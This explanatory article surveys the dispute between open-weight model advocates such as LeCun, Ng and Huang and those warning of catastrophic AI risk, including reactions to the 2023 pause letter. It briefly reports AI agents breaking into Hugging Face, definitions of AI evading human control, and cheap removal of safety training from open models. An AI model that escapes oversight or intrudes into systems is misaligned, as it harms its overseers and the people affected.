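# Open-model advocates and the dismissal of catastrophic AI risk as science fiction

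## Open-weight models, catastrophic risk and the people in the dispute

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Several of the best-known campaigners for such models also reject the idea that AI could wipe out humanity or escape human control. They have called warnings about this science fiction, fearmongering or the work of "doomers", a mostly unfriendly name for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely. The campaigners include the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the investor Marc Andreessen, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Their opponents include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells closed models. The dispute matters to lawmakers because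 fear of catastrophe is one of the main reasons given for restricting the release of weights.

### What a developer gives up on release

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, sets out seven levels of access to AI models. At the most restrictive level, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that people can use only through an app, such as the image generator Midjourney, then models that other programs can call, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, and then models that customers can also fine-tune, or train further on their own examples, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. People usually call these first four levels closed,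 because the developer still runs the model and can monitor, change or withdraw it. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. For a few other models, the developers also publish the training data and code. The term "open source" fits few of the famous open models, though people often use it for all of them. Meta, for example, attaches conditions to the Llama licence and does not publish the training code.

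When a model's weights are public, a hospital can run it on site without sending patient records to a supplier. Researchers can examine its internals, which some work on how models arrive at their answers requires. A small company can adapt it to a language that large developers have neglected. The same access also lets people remove its safeguards. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a July 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, cites a cost of less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 while keeping its performance.

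Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses most of its means of intervening. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list these losses in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer cannot see who uses the model, trace abuse to its source or make anyone install a fix. It cannot rely on watermarks in the output, because users can strip them. It also cannot recall the model, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Hosting sites can delist an open model, which will put off casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that after an uncontrolled release the matter is "entirely out of your hands", as NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) notes.

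The difference between open and closed models is partly one of degree. People also talk closed models out of their safeguards, and thieves could steal closed weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. The largest open models need expensive hardware and expertise to run or retrain, so Tse and colleagues think the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Many users are drawn to open models because the developer loses control of them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worries about AI takeover, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user.

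### The parts of catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" covers harm on a very large scale from AI, whether people misuse a system or lose control of it. How large is a matter of choice. California's legislators wrote a figure into Senate Bill 53, a law on developers of the most powerful models that took its final form in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

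- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Fifty people is far fewer than the whole human population, so someone who finds human extinction by AI absurd can still accept everything on that list. The legislators also excluded harm from information that is already public elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion is a legal version of *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do.

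Misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, is easier to picture than loss of control. In loss of control, AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot correct or stop them in time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares official definitions, which differ on how bad things must get before the term applies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* has a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions with tools) that escapes human control for a weekend might meet the European definition but would not meet the stricter one.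 Two people can therefore agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether anyone lost control.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for the severe version of loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and someone must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Experts who think such scenarios implausible usually deny the first condition or argue that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report leaves aside a slower, "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in charge.

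Extinction is the most extreme outcome, and it could happen in more than one way. A group of people might use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, or AI systems beyond human control might kill everyone. "Existential risk" is a broader term that also includes futures where humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects.

The case for caution about open weights rests mostly on misuse, while the phrase "science fiction" is mostly aimed at the idea of machines taking over. Speakers do not always keep the different risks apart, and a dismissal of one is easy to hear as a dismissal of all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the two problems separately and recommends different remedies. For open weights, it recommends testing what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm, and filtering dangerous material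 out of the training data. For loss of control, it recommends, among other things, clear red lines and checks on the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems. Tse and colleagues go further and leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that it does.

A successful argument that machine takeover is a fantasy would not answer the main objection to releasing weights, which is misuse. Likewise, proof that criminals misuse open models would not make extinction any more likely. Alexander notes that the two problems are connected in one way, because if developers ever learn to train a model not to turn against people, anyone who holds the weights can train that out again.

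### The advocates and their employers

LeCun, a professor at New York University, joined Facebook in 2013 to found its AI research laboratory and later became chief AI scientist at Meta, its parent company. He held that post when he said that AI would not take over the world or destroy humanity, as Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune. He still held it in February 2024, when he told TIME that the claim of an existential risk was "preposterous". OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk* (2024) reprints part of that interview. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* covers a social media exchange in June 2025 in which LeCun, still in the post, called Amodei a doomer. Meta was then the most prominent American publisher of open weights, so limits on release would have hurt his employer. LeCun gave a different reason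 for supporting openness in Geneva, where he argued that people will soon read everything through AI and will need many systems to choose from, as they need many newspapers, according to Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025).

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta, according to Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*. While reports of his exit were circulating, he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. His new company, AMI Labs, builds "world models", systems meant to predict what an action will do to their surroundings. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic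 Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) lists him as executive chairman and reports that the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia among the investors. The company's pitch depends on the claim that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI. LeCun did not change his view of extinction when he changed jobs. In October 2026 he told Fortune that he was not worried about it at all, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. His consistency is some evidence that he means what he says, but not strong evidence, because each job gave him a different reason to hold the view.

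Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he first made light of the worry in 2015. By 2023 he was running an online teaching company and a fund that builds AI start-ups, and in 2024 he joined Amazon's board. Start-ups that build products on other people's models gain from cheap, downloadable ones, as do many of the companies Andreessen backs. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose investments include the French open-model developer Mistral.

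Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, decided to publish the Llama weights and made the public case for it in 2024. He has been the least consistent of the five about releasing weights. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release as AI approached superintelligence.

Huang's position is different again, because Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models run on. He has said that he disagrees with almost everything Amodei says on the subject, and that Amodei believes AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, as quoted in Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. But when Nvidia, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and 22 other firms wrote to the US government in July 2026 in support of open weights, Huang said that the world needs both open and closed frontier models, according to The Indian Express.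 A general slowdown would cost Nvidia money. The same newspaper points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their own financial motive for keeping their best models exclusive.

Several of these speakers blame the warnings on effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Some members give priority to preventing disasters that could end humanity's future. The movement's donors and members have been prominent in AI safety work. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun pointed to the movement's part in funding Anthropic when he attacked the company's warnings in Paris in September 2026.

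### People who fit neither camp

Supporters of open models don't all dismiss catastrophic risk, nor does everyone who fears catastrophe want open models banned. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) studied a related dispute, between researchers of AI's present harms and researchers of its possible future ones. It found that people disagree on many separate questions, including the danger of open models, and that their positions on these questions need not line up.

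Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, publishes weights near the frontier. It also wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Under the framework, open developers should set lower warning thresholds than closed developers because they cannot intervene after release. The framework states an intention, and only Z.AI's later releases can show whether the company follows it. Before publishing two open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them for harm and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

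Other sceptics have no open-model product to defend, so a commercial interest in open weights does not explain their arguments, even if those arguments are flawed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 that AI is not an existential threat. Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, has long complained that talk of human-like AI distracts from the systems people build.

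Not everyone who fears an AI takeover opposes open weights. Alexander calls himself neutral and says that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. He argues that criminals who misuse open models will probably cause small disasters before large ones, and governments will react, whereas a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He would therefore rather focus political effort on the risk from superintelligence. He concedes that a few safety advocates have proposed policies under which open weights could not exist, though they regard this as collateral damage, not their goal. An open-model developer may reasonably find little comfort in that distinction. LeCun accuses Amodei of wanting open models made illegal, but Amodei said in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Anthropic did not sign that month's letter, though Alexander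 says OpenAI did.

The US government also took a mixed position. Its telecommunications agency accepted that release is irreversible and that safeguards are easy to remove, but still advised monitoring for risks and leaving the weights of existing models unrestricted (NTIA, 2024).

### Chronology, 2015 to 2026

| Date | Episode | Occasion or source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Ng compares fear of hostile AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars | Nvidia conference |
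| July 2017 | Zuckerberg calls AI doomsday talk irresponsible | Facebook broadcast |
| March 2023 | Open letter asks laboratories to pause training for six months | Bristow and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety |
| June 2023 | LeCun says AI will not destroy humanity | Taylor |
| June 2023 | Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World* | Essay |
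| July 2023 | Amodei warns senators about future open models | NDTV |
| February 2024 | LeCun calls existential risk "preposterous" | OODA Loop |
| July 2024 | US agency advises monitoring open weights without restricting them | NTIA |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 | Veto message |
| June 2025 | LeCun calls Amodei a doomer | The Decoder |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | AGORA |
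| November 2025 | LeCun accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture | The Decoder |
| November 2025 | LeCun announces his departure from Meta | Ngo |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into the model-sharing site Hugging Face | De Agostini |
| July 2026 | Technology companies sign a letter backing open weights | The Indian Express |
| September 2026 | LeCun answers Amodei's call for a slowdown | Alliancy |
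| November 2026 | Z.AI and Concordia AI publish their risk framework | Tse and colleagues |
| November 2026 | LeCun calls Amodei's position "medieval obscurantism" | NDTV |

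## What the words doomer, science fiction and fearmongering claim

LeCun's phrase "medieval obscurantism" is hard to test, but most of the other words in the dispute make more definite claims, each about something different. Calling a warning science fiction is a claim about what machines can or will do. "Doomer" describes the person who gives the warning, and "fearmongering" is an accusation about motive. Calling a narrative harmful is a claim about its effects on the people who hear it. Speakers often use several of these words together, and evidence for one claim can then be mistaken for evidence for all of them. But a company might exaggerate a real danger to win customers, and a true warning might frighten students away from a useful career.

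| Label | What it is about | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | The predicted event | A physical barrier, a long stall in the abilities it needs, or fair tests that keep finding nothing | The abilities or the behaviour appearing in working systems |
| Doomer | The speaker's beliefs | A high stated probability of catastrophe | A low stated probability |
| Fearmongering | The speaker's motive | Private statements that contradict the public ones | The same warning in private, or a warning that costs the speaker money |
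| Harmful narrative | The effects on listeners | Measured falls in enrolment, investment or safety work that follow from the warnings | No such falls, or larger benefits |

"Science fiction" needs the most care, because it can mean that an event is impossible, that it is a long way off, or that nobody has produced evidence for it. Proof that the event is impossible would settle the argument. The other two meanings leave it open, because a distant event could still happen and evidence may be missing because nobody has yet run the right test. A speaker who starts with "impossible" and retreats under questioning to "no evidence yet" is now making a much weaker claim, even if they still call the risk science fiction.

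Readers can partly test a charge of fearmongering by checking whether the speaker claimed more than the evidence supported. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a think-tank paper critical of AI alarm, suggests this approach by focusing on technique. It grants that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics make level-headed arguments, and it objects only to fear appeals and "threat inflation". The check can reveal exaggeration but not bad faith, because an honest mistake would look the same from outside.

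### From peak oil to AI

In February 2005 a member of an internet forum on peak oil, the point after which world oil production declines, sorted the site's best-known posters into optimists, moderates and doomers. The doomers thought it was "all over for the human race". Wiktionary still lists the oil sense of *doomer*, in which a severe depression leads to a Malthusian catastrophe, a collapse of population when resources run short. Some members cheerfully accepted the name, and one started a thread about being a happy doomer. But it was also a put-down, and Wiktionary quotes the environmental writer David Holmgren, who observed in 2009 that people who expected famine and war were called Malthusian or "just 'doomer'".

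In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. The word came to suggest despair as well as a forecast of disaster. In the climate debate, the scientist Michael Mann used "doomist" for writing that said it was too late to prevent collapse. Mann considers climate change a grave danger, but he attacked this writing because he thought it led to inaction.

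In debates about AI, people use "doomer" without Mann's distinction. Most of the people LeCun or Huang would call doomers campaign for measures such as a pause, a law or more safety research, which they would have little reason to do if they thought disaster was certain.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 as a play on effective altruism. Its followers want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible, and they call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. "E/acc" and "decel" describe what people want, whereas "doomer" describes what they expect. A trade unionist who wants to slow AI down to protect jobs could be a decel with no opinion about extinction, and someone who thinks catastrophe is likely but unstoppable would be a doomer and not a decel.

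Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in 2023 for people who want to speed up defensive technologies first. Amodei rejects the label "doomer" and told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025 that it made him very angry. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira, who does think catastrophe is likely, hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*.

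### Ng's Halloween letters

Ng has twice used the Halloween issue of The Batch, his company's newsletter, to write about fear of AI. In October 2023 he described asking people who worried about extinction how it could happen. The Batch (2023) lists two of their answers: a bad actor uses AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI system unintentionally drives humanity extinct. Ng objected mainly to the effects of such fears. The summary above the letter, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, states that AI "isn't likely to cause human extinction" and that worry about it is scaring young people away from the field. Application figures and student surveys could test the claim about young people. The claim about extinction is milder than it sounds, since a researcher who put the risk at 5% would agree with it.

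In the second letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, 30 October 2024), Ng begins by asking why some knowledgeable people warn of extinction and takeover in scenarios "based less on science than science fiction". In asking this, he assumes that they are wrong. C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for explaining why someone holds a mistaken belief before showing that it is mistaken. Ng had argued against the belief elsewhere, but in this letter he gives no argument that a takeover could not happen.

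Ng then lists incentives for raising alarm. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open-weight developers. Some entrepreneurs use the danger to excite investors, on the reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours. New rules also create customers for businesses that help with compliance, and Ng points to a conflict of interest involving a backer of SB 1047, the California bill. He also attributes some of the alarm to habit. People who are praised for mild warnings go on to make stronger ones, and they continue because they want to stay consistent with what they have already said.

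All of this could happen, and some of it surely does, but it fits some people much better than others. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, which is hard to explain as an attempt to burden Google's competitors. The same mechanisms also affect sceptics. Ng had been making light of the worry since 2015, so he had nine years of public statements to stay consistent with.

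Ng is more careful at the end of the letter than in the list. He accepts that AI has harmful applications. He says the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess", so he usually argues about a policy's effects, such as whether it would stifle open source. He also states his own loyalty to the AI community and to open source. He concludes that arguments on the substance matter most, and by that standard his list of incentives should matter very little.

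### Huang on No Priors

In January 2026, Huang made all four kinds of claim within a few minutes in an interview with two investors, No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative*. He started with "God AI", his term for a system that understands human language, genomes, proteins and physics "all supremely well". He said it might come "someday", on a biblical or galactic timescale, and doubted that any company believed it was close.

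Here "science fiction" means remote, a claim that events could prove wrong. It also sets an oddly high standard for danger, since a system could break into computer networks without mastering proteins, or help someone make a pathogen without mastering physics. Huang added that if people took God AI seriously, governments would have no point in making policy, because it would work around any policy. People who fear superintelligence say much the same about its ability to evade policy, but conclude that governments should act before anyone builds it.

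Huang said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage by painting a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", according to TechSpot. He said this did not help people, industry, society or governments. He asked what executives and PhDs intended when they described such futures to governments and, according to Gizmodo, why they wanted regulations "to suffocate startups". When a host asked whether the aim was regulatory capture, Huang replied that he could not guess what they had in mind. Moments later he called their intentions "clearly deeply conflicted", saying they were chief executives advocating for themselves.

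Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, who thinks Huang is both promoting his own interests and sincerely optimistic. Amodei could likewise be both self-interested and sincere.

Huang did offer an argument about safety itself. He said that if AI becomes very cheap, millions of other AIs can watch any one AI. This helps only if the monitors do not share the faults of the system they watch. He also said that the first part of safety is that a product works as advertised, as with a car. This is partly right, since work on capability has made models more reliable, but a model that works as advertised can still help a criminal.

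Huang made this concession after one of the hosts repeated a friend's saying that doomers sound smart at dinner parties while optimists drive humanity forward. He answered that it was too simplistic to call everything the doomers say irrelevant, and that "a lot of very sensible things are being said". Landymore, in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, notes that Huang gave no examples. Huang objected to the balance of the messaging, saying that when 90% of it is about doom, it scares people away from investments that would make AI safer. He gave no source for the 90%, though the figure could be checked. Later in the conversation he described demand for computing as "insane" and said that every start-up was short of capacity, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the messaging scares investors away.

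The tone had hardened by July 2026, when Huang told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". In the same interview he urged policymakers not to let "science fiction" guide them. Washington was then considering whether to restrict powerful open models from China (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). Huang could consistently believe that doomers are sensible about cyberattacks and wrong about extinction, but calling extinction nonsense doesn't address the worries about Chinese models, which concerned security and stolen intellectual property.

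### Jordan in Libération

Michael Jordan chooses his words more carefully. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération, Cerf (2026) suggested that Jordan had long considered the concept of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) absurd. "Not absurd," Jordan replied, "but let's say it's a science-fiction term." He doesn't object to people discussing it as science fiction, but he thinks that when it dominates, it becomes very harmful to technology, young people and the outlook of whole countries. Like Ng and Huang, he offers no measurement of the harm.

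Cerf asked Jordan about Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about an existential threat. Jordan replied that many young employees of such companies are naive and come from philosophy or the humanities, not engineering. He said they resign knowing that it will bring attention and let them feel virtuous, and claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. The remark about money does not fit Coxon if, as NDTV reported in September 2026, he left before his equity vested.

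Jordan argues more fully against Hinton. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain functions and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make any number of copies and pool what the copies learn, which would lead to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan says none of these steps is credible. But anyone can copy a file of weights, and developers already train one model on many machines at once and merge what each has learned. The first step also doesn't sound much like Hinton, who said in 2023 that he had begun to suspect that digital networks learn differently from brains and perhaps better. Jordan's doubt is most convincing when applied to the step from pooled learning to runaway growth.

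That doubt rests on a view about what intelligence is. In a text for the Collège de France, Jordan writes that much of human intelligence is social and cultural in origin, and that AI research needs concepts from economics, such as markets and incentives, as well as more data and computing power. If so, it is wrong to picture progress as a single mind growing cleverer in isolation. This may not be reassuring, because AI agents can also trade, communicate and divide up work.

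He also uses the phrase more narrowly than Huang does. Asked about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, he mainly blames bad engineering practice. He reserves "science fiction" for the idea that the agents were self-aware and looking for a way to destroy humans. Few serious warnings depend on self-awareness, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not list it among the conditions for loss of control.

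### People whom the labels fit badly

"Doomer" can mean someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, but people often use it for anyone who treats the risk as real. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% is a doomer only in the second sense, since she expects humanity to survive. A critic who does not separate the two senses can argue that catastrophe is improbable and treat that as a refutation of her view. To answer her, he would have to show that the chance is far below 5%, or that a 5% risk does not justify what she wants to do about it.

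People also use the word in disputes that aren't about extinction. Fortune (2025) reports that in June 2025 a reporter asked Huang about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He also said that safe AI should be developed "in the open" and not "in a dark room", which is an argument about transparency that would matter even if no one had ever worried about extinction.

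Someone who fears engineered pathogens but not rogue AI is even harder to dismiss by comparing her fear to a film. In her scenario, a person makes the pathogen with help from an AI that follows instructions. Whether she is right depends on biology, on how much a model adds to what textbooks already offer, and on how well screening and vaccines work. Ng heard this worry from the people he consulted in 2023, so he knew that some extinction warnings were about people misusing AI rather than AI taking over.

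Z.AI warns of catastrophe and also publishes its models' weights. This weakens the accusation that such warnings are meant to get open models banned, because an open-model company would have no reason to want that. It might still want attention or regulators' approval. A critic might also ask why it releases any models if it believes its own warnings. The company can answer that today's models are below the threshold for catastrophic risk and later ones may not be, which is consistent as long as it tests them.

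### From "like a film" to "false"

Many dismissals imply that a scenario is false because it resembles a film and films are made up. But many things in films and novels later happened, because writers borrow from science and scientists sometimes borrow from fiction. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. Many other fictional weapons were never built, so resemblance to fiction is weak evidence either way. Pointing out that someone fears AI only because of a film shows that the fear is unsupported, but it does not show that the feared event is impossible.

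A better argument is that people tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though adding details can never make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Forecasters who got the longer story gave higher probabilities. That cannot be right, because for any events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

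A story in which an AI copies itself, hides, earns money, orders materials and releases a virus has five steps. If each step has a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 17% chance, though it may feel more likely. The sceptics therefore have a fair point against vivid scenarios. Their point is weaker against the general claim that AI might cause a catastrophe by some route, because that claim is at least as probable as the most likely single route. The point also applies to optimistic scenarios, such as the one on the same podcast in which Huang asked listeners to imagine a billion robots and the largest repair industry on the planet.

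### The same words from critics of the industry

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also dismiss extinction warnings and complain of hype. Both are known for a 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without understanding them. Bristow and colleagues collect the objections of researchers in this tradition, while cautioning that the camp is partly a stereotype. Some have called the warnings fearmongering or "criti-hype", criticism that accepts the industry's boasts about its products as true. They also object to people who assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence. Ng could agree with nearly all of these objections.

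Huang treats the weakness of the extinction story as a reason for governments to hold back, while Gebru and Bender treat it as a reason for governments to deal with what AI companies are already doing. When Gebru, Bender and their co-authors responded to the 2023 pause letter, they called for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce. On regulation they are closer to many of the people they criticise than to Huang, since Bristow and colleagues find that researchers of present harms and researchers of future ones support many of the same proposals.

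Their critique is not an argument for releasing weights either. Publishing weights does not disclose the training data they want to see. Someone who objects to a model because it learned from other people's work without consent, or because it produces abusive images, would still object if anyone could download it.

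## How open-model advocates answered the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

The pause letter and the extinction statement brought warnings about AI catastrophe to a general audience in the spring of 2023, and LeCun, Ng and other supporters of open models soon answered both. Some replied that the danger was imaginary. Others argued that the proposed remedies were worse than the danger, which could be true even if the danger is real. Several people made both arguments, sometimes in the same conversation.

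### What the texts asked for

The first text, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter, dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, oversight of large pools of computing power and public funding for safety research.

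The letter asked about propaganda, lost jobs and whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it did not mention extinction by name. It did not propose limits on open weights either. Its closest proposal was for watermarking systems that would help track leaked models.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and 27,565 had by 5 May. They included Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. Emad Mostaque also signed; his company, Stability AI, helped to create Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not on the institute's list of prominent signatories. The organisers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about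 FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the text had spread before they were ready and that some people had maliciously added false names.

The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the second text on 30 May (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The center's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, in which the signatories call for the world to treat reducing the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should treat pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading closed laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and Mostaque also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta", according to the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

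The extinction statement proposes no remedy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. Gates, for example, had opposed the pause in April, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023). Critics who wanted to attack a policy turned instead to the proposals of some signatories. Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* that OpenAI and Microsoft were backing a framework under which new agencies would license the training of very large models.

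### Against the pause

On 7 April LeCun and Ng held an online talk titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). An edited transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, records LeCun's first reaction, which was that a delay in research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He was still using the word "obscurantism" against Amodei in 2026.

Open-model advocates mainly disputed the premise that dangerous AI might arrive soon. Ng said that before an AI could escape and overpower people, somebody would have to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He thought that would probably take decades. The system would then have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them, which he considered implausible for decades and perhaps centuries. LeCun had "no question" that machines would equal or surpass people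 in every domain within the next few decades, soon enough for many people alive in 2023 to see it. But he thought it premature to discuss their safety before anyone had a blueprint, and compared doing so to designing seatbelts for a car that does not exist.

Ng accepted one precedent for caution, the containment measures for recombinant DNA experiments that biologists agreed on at Asilomar, California, in 1975. He thought they were right because a new pathogen might escape and no government could shut it off. He thought AI was different because governments can make companies shut down their servers. That does not work once people have copies of the weights, and the weights of Meta's LLaMA had leaked online the month before the talk. Ng could fairly say that LLaMA was too weak to matter, but it is awkward for a supporter of open models to rely on a safeguard that open release removes.

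LeCun also distinguished research from products. He was happy for governments to regulate products that endanger the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but saw no point in regulating research and development. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell complained that critics had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. The letter does say it is not asking for a pause on AI development in general. LeCun's distinction also supports his objection less than it first appears to, because the letter's main demand concerned the successors to GPT-4, and later in the talk he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research.

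The two men then turned to the proposed six-month pause. Ng did not believe that competing laboratories and countries would slow down voluntarily, and he thought a law to make them do so would be "terrible innovation policy". In a newsletter after the talk, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) added that six months would make little difference to a journey of decades. That depends on how far away AGI is. Half a year is 1% of the time left if AGI is 50 years away but 10% if it is five years away, and the months just before a dangerous system arrives may be worth more than earlier ones. So this objection to the pause rests partly on the forecast also used to dismiss the danger, that AGI is decades away.

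LeCun compared the proposed pause to the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press. He conceded that printing had contributed to a couple of centuries of religious war in Europe, but judged it good overall because it also spread science and democracy. This argument will not reassure someone who fears extinction, because no one would survive to see the long-run benefits.

The two sides were closer on measures other than a pause than their tone suggests. Ng called for more safety research, auditing, transparency and public funding. The letter also called for auditing and for public funding of safety research.

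### A public laboratory, and the charge of science fiction

LAION, a German non-profit that had built the training data for Stable Diffusion, published its answer on 29 March. In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) called slowing down "understandable but untenable". They disputed that a pause would make AI safer, arguing that companies and states would carry on in secret while public researchers lost the ability to examine advanced systems. They asked the European Union, the United States, Britain and other countries to build a facility with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Elected institutions would oversee the facility, and its models would be open source.

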